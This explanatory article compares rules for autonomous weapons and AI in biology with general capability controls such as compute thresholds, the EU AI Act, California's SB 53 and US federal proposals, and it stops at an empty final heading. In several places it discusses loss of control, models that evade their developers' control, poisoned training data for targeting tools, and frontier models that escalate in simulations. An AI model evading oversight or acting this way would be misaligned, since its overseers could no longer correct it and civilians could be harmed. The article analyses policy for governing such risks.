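# Rules for autonomous weapons and for AI in biology, compared with general controls on AI capability

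## What do weapons rules and AI capability controls each regulate?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence in two broad ways. A capability control applies to an AI model because of how powerful it is, or how much computing its developer used to build it, whatever people later do with it. A specific rule applies to one use, one weapon or one danger, whatever the size of the AI model. The extra duties that the European Union's AI Act places on developers of the largest models are a capability control. A ban on weapons that attack people without an operator's decision would be a specific rule. So is a requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA check what their customers order.

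The two kinds of rule have mostly developed in different institutions, and each has its own vocabulary. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, chiefly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The UN handles civilian AI elsewhere. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe a clear separation, in which the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI that the General Assembly set up in 2025 deal only with non-military uses.

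### Models, compute and thresholds

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, includes language models, image and video generators, and robot-control models in this category. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Developers build such a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed it vast amounts of text, images or audio for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Each time the model makes a mistake, the training software adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, which are the strengths of its internal connections. Post-training then refines the model for particular purposes. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, filters and web access, to make an AI system.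 ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. The same model can be part of both a homework helper and a military planning tool.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. For language models, engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training data. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations each parameter takes part in when the model processes a token, plus about four more when the software calculates the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is slightly more than the 10^25 FLOP above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". An amount of training compute above which legal duties begin is called a compute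 threshold. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Rules that count training operations use them as a stand-in for a model's capability, which is what worries people but is hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. A company has to be able to find out whether a law covers it, preferably before it spends money on training, and it can calculate training compute from its own plans before the run starts. Critics dispute how closely compute tracks capability.

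Arms control relies on measurable triggers as well. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, gives an example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A weapon that scatters smaller explosives falls outside the ban on cluster munitions only if it carries fewer than ten of them, and each is designed to detect and engage a single target object and to disable itself electronically if it fails. An inspector can count the explosives, but it is much harder to see from the outside whether a weapon chooses its own target, because that depends on who, or what, carries out each step of an attack.

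### One strike, from detection to attack

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar mounted on a truck behind the front. Sensors first have to detect an object. Then a person or a machine identifies it as a radar truck, selects it as the target, and engages it, which means applying force. The table shows how the strike would proceed with four kinds of equipment.

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Guided missile | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
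|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the truck as a radar | Operator, watching live video | Crew, before launch | Software suggests, an analyst checks | Weapon, after launch |
| Select this truck | Operator | Crew | Software ranks it, an officer approves | Weapon |
| Engage it | Operator fires | Missile steers itself to the chosen truck | A separate weapon, on the officer's order | Weapon |
| What the person knows at the last decision | This truck, now | This truck, a short flight away | This truck, as the software presents it | A type of target, an area and a period |

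A weapon can contain a lot of automation without being autonomous under the ICRC's definition. A remotely piloted drone can navigate by itself, and a guided missile can lock on to its target and chase it, but neither ability is enough because a person has still picked the target. The ICRC also excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets or plans while a person formally decides.

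An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals, and it attacks when the readings match a stored "target profile". For example, an army might launch a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then crashes into a target it finds, with a profile of the signals from a truck-mounted radar. A commander who sends it out for two hours over 400 square kilometres knows roughly what it will hit, but not which truck it will hit, or where or when.

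A weapon can be fully autonomous without modern AI and with hardly any computing. A landmine fits the ICRC's description, as do the close-in guns that some warships use against incoming missiles. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s, uses simple tracking functions to seek out radars.

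Diplomats have argued over whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should require it to "identify" targets as well as select and engage them, partly because some states fear that a looser definition would cover guided missiles. A December 2025 draft from the CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses all three verbs. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the convention's 128 member states agreed in September 2026 on basic elements for a definition.

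### What the law of war asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already covers every strike in the table. Three of its duties come up constantly in debates about autonomous weapons:

- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Wounded or surrendering soldiers have protection too.
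- Proportionality: attackers must hold back if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precaution: attackers must do everything feasible to spare civilians, which includes checking the target, choosing the weapon with care and calling off the attack if the facts change.

A radar truck is easy to classify under the rule of distinction because it is military by nature. A utility truck that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while its use contributes to the fighting, and fleeing civilians may be driving a truck of the same shape. People are even harder to classify. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and another about to shoulder one, whose movements could look alike to a sensor.

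Autonomy changes when people must judge a strike. If a school bus stops beside the radar, a drone operator can wait for it to leave, but a commander who activated a loitering munition an hour ago had to allow for the bus in advance. On the ICRC's reading of the law, users must judge before activation every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. They cannot hand that judgement to the weapon, because the duties bind states and people, "not machines", as many delegations put it. Human control means the judgement and the power to intervene that people must keep over the use of force.

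### AI tools in biology

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each is a chain of amino acids, and a stretch of DNA encodes their order. A biological AI tool is a specialised model trained on protein or DNA data for tasks such as predicting a protein's shape or designing proteins or whole genomes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes some biological AI tools as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt them to many tasks within biology. These include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, and Evo 2, which works with genomes. A law that uses the term "general-purpose" therefore has to specify whether it covers such models.

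Biological AI tools are dual-use, meaning that an ability useful in medicine could also be used to make a weapon. In one early demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic, and it made them more toxic instead. Chatbots can also explain laboratory procedures and help with troubleshooting, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) can now operate specialist biological software for someone who only types requests in plain language.

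Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more likely a person is to complete a dangerous task with an AI system than with other tools. In a typical uplift study, one group of volunteers uses an AI system, another uses only the internet, and researchers compare their results. Because the real task would be illegal or reckless, the volunteers usually do a similar but harmless one, such as growing a low-risk bacterium.

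### The model, the use and the physical item

A rule about any of these technologies has to attach to something, and there are three main candidates.

AI capability controls regulate the model. Lawmakers can require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, protect its weights from theft or limit who may use it. These duties start before anyone has put the model to a particular purpose, and they fall on whoever builds or distributes it.

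Other rules regulate how people use a technology, and they bind commanders, laboratories or customers. Examples include a limit on where an army may send an autonomous weapon and a clause in a supplier's contract that forbids certain military applications. Bruun and colleagues report that when the UN secretary-general asked for views on military AI in 2025, many states wanted frameworks based on how armed forces apply AI rather than on the technology itself.

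Finally, a rule can apply to a physical item, whether a weapon, a chip or DNA. Examples are export controls on advanced chips and synthesis screening, in which DNA suppliers check each customer's identity and the sequence they ordered.

Rules for a single weapon can shift from regulating its use to banning it, as happened with some landmines. In 1996 states tightened the rules on using mines, requiring measures such as fences and monitoring to keep civilians away. Most states found this insufficient for mines that a person sets off, and in 1997 they agreed a treaty banning those mines. The treaty did not ban mines designed for vehicles.

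Two rules can both apply to physical items and still differ in how general they are. Advanced chips can help train almost any AI model, so controls on chips restrain AI capability in general. Screening DNA orders, by contrast, targets one danger, and it works the same way whether the customer designed the sequence with a frontier model, with a specialist tool or by hand.

### Three cases

A cheap quadcopter can carry a camera and a small target-recognition model trained on pictures of military vehicles. In each frame of video, the model draws a box around an object, labels it (as a "tank", for example) and scores how well the picture fits the label. If an operator must confirm each attack, the quadcopter is a remotely piloted drone. If the software may attack anything above a certain score, it is an autonomous weapon, even though the model and hardware are the same. Simmons-Edler and colleagues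 note that a loitering munition may switch between such modes according to the mission. The deployed systems they list include Ukraine's Saker Scout quadcopter and Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition that reportedly has AI-based targeting. They also warn that a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests can misidentify them in a desert, and that operators may not notice in time. A rule on use could limit the drone's targets, area and flying time, while a rule on the physical item would have to distinguish it from a civilian quadcopter with a camera.

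A military planning system could use a frontier model to read and summarise intelligence reports, then draft a list of targets with a plan for striking each one. Officers would approve or reject the drafts, and other weapons would carry out the attacks. By 2024 the United States had deployed Project Maven, which supports command and targeting, and the company Scale AI had demonstrated Defense Llama, a language model for similar work. A compute threshold could cover the model in such a system, because its developer trained it at great expense for general use. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the system, because a person formally makes each decision. That person may not exercise real judgement, however. People tend to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is called automation bias, and commanders may defer to planning advice that is wrong.

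The protein design tool involves no weapon, at least initially. AlphaProteo, from Google DeepMind, generates designs for new proteins. A researcher might ask such a tool for a protein that sticks to a particular part of a virus, receive candidate sequences, order DNA that encodes them, and have cells produce the proteins for testing. Many designs fail, so laboratory work is still necessary, but testing them is much faster than designing proteins by hand. Google DeepMind controls access to the model itself by restricting AlphaProteo to selected researchers. Other tools have open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and their developers cannot recall the copies. A laboratory's safety rules govern how such tools are used. If someone outside any laboratory's supervision designs something harmful with an open tool, the DNA order may be the first chance for another person to examine the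 design.

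## How do writers tell the risks apart?

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats autonomous weapons separately from biological weapons. It proposes a law under which qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The essay discusses autonomous weapons later, as a civil liberties issue, and the remedies it proposes there do not involve compute.

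### Why Amodei treats weapons separately

Amodei wants autonomous weapons to be accountable, so they, and especially any systems that coordinate or direct them, should respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal review panel or the courts might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the systems to seek out and obey legitimate authority. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, ideally by police as well as soldiers. He sees a "legitimate case" for using them against foreign adversaries, and gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example.

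In a legislative framework published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) said it chose the four dangers because it thinks each would cause harm that is severe, hard to reverse and plausibly within reach of frontier models soon. A drone army in the wrong hands might meet the same conditions, so severity alone cannot explain why weapons are on a separate list. The difference seems to be who does the harm. Soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and Amodei fears that a fully automated force would not. Such a force does harm by working as designed for the wrong commander. Testing a model before release could not reveal that problem, because it lies in the chain of command.

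In January, Amodei (2026) had made a similar split in *The Adolescence of Technology*, between misuse by small actors, chiefly with biological and cyber weapons, and misuse by large ones, where the worst outcome is totalitarian government. He placed swarms of autonomous weapons in the second group, along with mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI strategic advisers, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he urged democracies at that time to be very cautious about developing such weapons. By June he was calling for a domestic ban and an off switch.

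The June proposal for testing combines general and specific rules. It uses training compute to determine which models must be tested, and a list of four particular dangers to determine what the testers look for. Amodei had waited to ask for binding tests because he thought a law written in 2023 or 2024 might well have aimed at the wrong things. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. With a rigid list, he wrote, requirements that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The same could happen with the four dangers in the proposal, and Anthropic's framework allows the list to be changed.

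### Surveillance and targeting now

*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, argued that policymakers had fixated on the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that AI might one day help someone build. It said they had neglected the ways armed forces were already using AI, mostly for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

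The authors think this focus also led regulators to the wrong tools. Regulators who fear a future model that could help make a pathogen naturally turn to compute thresholds and secrecy about model weights. Neither measure restricts an army that trains a small model for one military task, and such a model can do that task better than a large one.

Their alternative is to control data. Researchers first developed deep neural networks, the basis of today's models, between the 1960s and the 1980s, and export rules already cover many of the components of an AI system, so only what these systems have learned is unique to them. Much of that is personal, because developers train commercial models on details about people that companies gather to sell advertising or scrape from the web. In one 2024 demonstration, someone fed matches from a face-recognition service into a language model, which inferred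 strangers' names and jobs. Keeping the weights secret does not protect such data, because attackers can recover training examples by querying a model and studying its answers. Attempts to make models "unlearn" particular records have exposed those records to reconstruction.

Khlaaf and colleagues therefore recommend treating personal data in training sets as a security risk, and extending limits on the transfer of such data to cover the models trained on it. They also want armed forces to find out whether they could build their own models without basing them on commercial ones.

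The paper's main evidence of harm comes from Gaza, where Israel used three systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. These relied on personal data and, according to the paper, facilitated a significant civilian death toll. None of the three is a foundation model, the paper's term for a general-purpose model, so they are good evidence that targeting software can do grave harm without being large or general. They are weaker evidence about commercial models, since a state with its own intelligence service has other ways to compile a list of people. For commercial models, the paper relied largely on sales pitches, such as a proposal to use the image generator DALL-E to help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield. A rule about personal data would also not affect a loitering munition that hunts for radar trucks.

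A year later, two of the same authors, Khlaaf and West (2025), asked how safe a military system has to be. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they wrote that AI "is not itself a weapon" but a way to support decisions or automate tasks, so armed forces should hold it to the safety standards they already apply to other critical equipment. Those standards require a stated purpose and a tolerable level of harm. For example, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies have begun to set risk limits themselves, which the companies justify by citing an arms race with China and speculative threats to human existence. They argue that democratic institutions should decide how much risk the public will bear.

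### What the AI contributes to an attack

Simmons-Edler and colleagues define AI weapons by what the AI does. They want extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria:

- Machine learning is necessary for the system to function, and brings risks specific to AI, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
- At least one capability that depends on machine learning helps to decide or advise on the use of lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person supervises.

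This definition and the ICRC's each cover systems that the other leaves out. The ICRC counts a landmine as an autonomous weapon, but not software that only advises. Simmons-Edler and colleagues exclude the landmine, and also the old Harpy, because it behaves predictably. But they include Lavender and the language models that draft plans for commanders. Both definitions cover a drone that picks its own targets with trained recognition software.

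Writers distrust labels such as "fully autonomous" because they exclude so much. One influential definition covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention, and hardly any deployed weapon does that. Writers also distrust "human in the loop", because automation bias can make a person's approval a formality.

Most of the battlefield dangers these writers describe are malfunctions. An armed system on a border patrol, for example, might mistake warning shots for an attack and fire back. Better testing would reduce such errors, and they propose a standing international consortium to write and update the standards. But they would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even with human oversight, and from issuing battlefield orders to human soldiers, no matter how well the system performs.

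The second criterion is very broad. A language model that summarises reports for a targeting team arguably advises on the use of force, and so might a translation program if officers act on the messages it translates. Regulators would have to find out how officers use the software, because its size and marketing material would not show this.

### Stopping the harm further down

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, care less about which model someone used than about where a defender can stop the harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish accidents, misuse and misalignment. In an accident the system fails, and in misuse a person intends harm. In misalignment nobody intends harm and the system follows its design or instructions, but these did not capture what people wanted. They call catastrophic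 misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero.

Biological attack falls under misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the information to recognise misuse. Someone planning to steal passwords might use AI to read an employee's public posts and then write that person a persuasive email. Each step is innocent by itself, and the purpose is apparent only in the attacker's own program, which combines the steps. A model strict enough to refuse such requests would also refuse them from marketing staff. Email filters and browser warnings are better defences, and they worked against human fraudsters long before AI. For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the equivalent defences where people buy materials and where suppliers screen orders.

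They extended the argument in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such bottleneck for AI, because the core techniques are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months. If a country relied mainly on keeping powerful models scarce, a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo its defences. A biological attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and learn practical laboratory skills that people rarely write down. Defenders can act on each of those steps without limiting AI.

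None of this transfers easily to weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. A more basic difficulty is that a company that sells DNA can refuse an order, but usually only an army's own commanders and lawyers can stop it from attacking a target.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Amodei partly about whether defenders in biology can keep up. Much of their confidence comes from cybersecurity, where defenders had the same bug-finding tools as attackers and often knew the systems better. Amodei expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage and a catastrophe could be far worse. He seems right about this, since a software company can send out a patch overnight and nobody can do that for human immunity. That is a reason to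 want more than one line of defence, including one at the DNA supplier. In its framework, Anthropic asks for limits on models as well as safeguards at DNA suppliers, and for public investment to make attacks harder "wherever the capability originates". The remaining dispute is whether the limits on models are worth having. Narayanan and Kapoor think they would delay an attacker by a few months at most, and would tempt governments into ever wider control over what people may publish. They admit that governments have done little so far to build the defences they prefer.

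### The case that it is all one danger

All these divisions assume that the dangers have separate causes. The opposing view is that they share one cause, the growing general capability of AI, and that separate rules address only its effects. Amodei's own writing supplies much of the argument for this view. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that when developers add computing power and training tasks, models improve predictably at almost any mental ability that researchers can test. He expects a future model to order materials, direct experiments and control robots or laboratory equipment. Axios wrote in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the outputs could range from words and videos to biological agents or weapons systems.

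In the June essay, Amodei imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research. A country three years behind might be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If AI develops this way, a treaty about one kind of drone would leave most of the military advantage in place.

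The writer Derek Thompson, to whom Narayanan and Kapoor were replying, argues that AI brings risks that even its developers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government powers. Amodei points to cybersecurity, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models had become a real threat to banks and infrastructure. He believes biological risks may soon follow. If legislators write a new rule for each danger as it appears, they could always be late.

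This argument is persuasive where the attacker mainly lacks knowledge. A model that gets better at science generally will probably also get better at explaining how to grow a virus, whether or not its developer wants that. The argument is much weaker for weapons already in use. The Harpy needed no modern AI, Lavender is not a general-purpose model, and the target-recognition software on a cheap drone would be just as dangerous if every frontier laboratory closed.

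Amodei does not conclude that one general rule would be enough. In January he asked governments to "intervene as surgically as possible", and his June essay includes separate rules for weapons. But he has since moved closer to general control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed limits on how far AI may speed up its own development, and a slower pace for frontier AI as a whole. Those measures would affect every use of the models.

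Some writers want to separate AI by capability alone. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, divides it into "Powerful AI" and "Boring AI", and would reserve government intervention for proven risks at the frontier. Frazier had civilian regulation in mind, and his division would work badly in war, where a drone's target-recognition model can be lethal even if it counts as "Boring AI".

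### Five criteria

Much of the disagreement is about a few questions that apply to each danger. The table covers five of them for autonomous weapons, an AI-assisted biological attack, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it.

| Criterion | Autonomous weapons | Biological attack with AI help | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Mostly states | Mostly individuals or small groups | The AI system, with no human attacker |
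| Is the use lawful? | Often, if the attack obeys humanitarian law | No, though much of the same research is | Usually, since people were using the system for something else |
| Which input is scarce? | Data on real targets and battle conditions | Laboratory skill, materials and equipment | Training compute |
| Does danger grow with model size? | Weakly, as small models can select targets | Partly, as large models give better advice but small specialised tools also matter | Probably strongly |
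| Does harm come from success or malfunction? | Either | Success | A form of malfunction |

Rules for autonomous weapons can target states, which can sign treaties and have officers who can stand trial. Proposals for biology place duties on companies, such as those that develop AI models or sell DNA, because an individual planning an attack would not agree to any rules.

A rule has to make finer distinctions when some uses of a weapon are lawful. Nobody may use a biological weapon, so a developer can try to make its model refuse all help with one, although vaccine researchers may need some of the same knowledge. An army may lawfully attack a radar truck, so a rule on autonomous weapons has to separate that strike from an unlawful one by the same machine.

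The last criterion divides the writers on autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry mostly about machines that fail, a danger that better testing should reduce. Amodei describes a drone army that would be dangerous because it works as intended. Making the drones more accurate would spare some bystanders, but it would also make the army more useful to someone seizing power.

The entries on model size are the least certain. Small models can already select targets, but larger ones may become much better at coordinating many weapons. The biology entry depends on how much more uplift larger models give.

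### When a frontier model helps to pick targets

The categories in the table overlap when an army uses a frontier model to draft a list of targets for officers to approve. A state is acting, the use may be lawful and a person formally decides, which suggests treating the system like other military equipment. But some of its faults come from the frontier model. Khlaaf and colleagues cite simulations in which off-the-shelf models often made decisions that encouraged escalation, in hard-to-predict patterns. They also warn that outsiders can plant malicious examples in the web pages that developers use for training. An enemy could in principle corrupt a targeting tool before the army buys it.

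Testers working from Amodei's list of four dangers could pass this model without checking whether it can distinguish a barracks from a school. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it either. The model meets the two criteria that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose, which is a good reason to prefer their definition in this case.

The distinction is also less clear when one model builds another. An army could use a frontier model to write the software for a drone and train its small recognition model. A compute threshold would apply to the frontier model but not to the one that selects the target. Amodei's testing proposal covers automated research only where it could accelerate cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. It does not list drone research, although he expects AI to do a great deal of it.

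Something similar can happen in biology when an AI agent operates a protein design tool for an unskilled user. Testing only the agent or only the tool could understate what they can do together.

Amodei's remedy for autonomous weapons brings back the problem of loss of control. He suggests training the systems that direct these weapons to recognise and obey legitimate authority. Developers would then face the same difficulty as with any frontier model, which is making sure that it does what they intend even in circumstances they did not foresee. If they failed, an army would be unable to control its own weapons.

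A data centre can be hard to classify as civilian or military because it might run software for homework help and for drawing up target lists at the same time. Under the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol, a civilian object becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that it remains unclear how this rule applies to AI models and the computers that run them.

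## What do general AI laws cover, and why do they leave out the military?

General AI laws mostly regulate the companies that build large models and place few or no duties on militaries that use them. The European Union's AI Act excludes military systems, while California's main AI law leaves lawful federal government activity out of its definition of catastrophic risk. This difference in wording affects what the model's developer still has to do.

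### From trigger to sanction

A company that plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to sell the model in Europe must notify the European Commission, because the run exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The notice is due within two weeks of the company learning that it will cross the threshold. The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if it considers that model just as capable.

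Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market has to write technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses a systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the company to test it, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The company must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

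"Systemic risk" has a broad legal meaning that includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread at scale. A code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025 is more specific and requires companies that sign it to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and large-scale harmful manipulation.

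Companies and regulators are still unsure which incidents the law covers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two cases from 2026, one involving the software repository RubyGems and one a breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first, and has not said whether it reported the second to the Commission's AI Office. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in without such a result may not count.

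Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The same 3 × 10^25 FLOP model would fall outside California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law applies to models starting at 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning, and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to the state is normally 15 days, but 24 hours if people are in imminent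 danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
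- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation but cannot block a model. *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature* contrasts this with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required shutdown controls and prohibited the release of unreasonably risky models. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 lacks verification. The law requires a company to keep its own promises but does not require an outsider to check. Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough."

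Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and she and the legislature agreed to bring its terms close to those of California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost them up to $3 million. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

### What Washington has proposed

The federal government has no general AI law of this kind. In an executive order of June 2026, President Trump asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their models before release, Quartz reported. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) puts the access period at up to 30 days and notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but calls the result a licensing system in practice. In the same month the Commerce Department had used export controls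 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

The main bill in Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It uses California's 10^26 FLOP threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Every developer above the threshold would have to publish a report with each new model. Those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would have to hire a licensed outside evaluator to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before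 the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Anthropic's June framework has a lower compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP, but applies only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. According to Anthropic's summary, fines would rise with global revenue and repeated violations. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft omits chemical and nuclear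 weapons, which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both list.

The two bills also differ in how the government could stop a model. If an evaluator found that a new model gave dangerous help to someone trying to make a pathogen, both bills would require the evaluator to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could then order the company to stop using the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

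Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluator. It would have to consider the harm to the developer, its users and the public from blocking the model, but the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Judges would presumably hear about that harm anyway, since Commerce would be in court to prove it. If the danger is imminent, the delay caused by going to court looks like the bigger problem. A company whose own models were just withdrawn has reason to want a judge involved, but the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates and hearings also limit misuse of the power.

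After safety advocates attacked the draft, an Anthropic official said the company would revise its wording on state laws. Both bills would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Besides the two limits on the pace of AI development, he asked for risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside the companies. He said a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could be stricter in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A separate effort in the Senate would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but those talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

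| Measure | Trigger | Risks listed | Power to block | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Broad "systemic risk"; four main risks in the code of practice | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Excludes exclusively military systems |
| California SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, evading control | No | Lawful federal activity is not a catastrophic risk |
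| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's | Close to California's | No | Close to California's |
| Executive order, June 2026 | The most capable models, if companies cooperate | National security implications | None in the order itself | Aims at what models mean for national security |
| Anthropic framework, June 2026 | 10^25 FLOP plus a revenue or spending test | Biological, cyber, loss of control, automated research | Yes | Not in the published summary |
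| Anthropic draft bill, October 2026 | Frontier models | Biological weapon, cyberattack, evading control | Yes, through a court | None reported |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Frontier AI | Misuse, loss of control, AI that improves itself | Yes, including risky training | Not one of the five principles |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 FLOP, with tiers by revenue and spending | California's three, plus help with cyber weapons | Yes, by temporary order | Lawful federal activity is not a catastrophic risk |

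Whether training compute is a good trigger is a separate dispute. Raising or lowering the number would not change the last column.

### The wording of the exclusions

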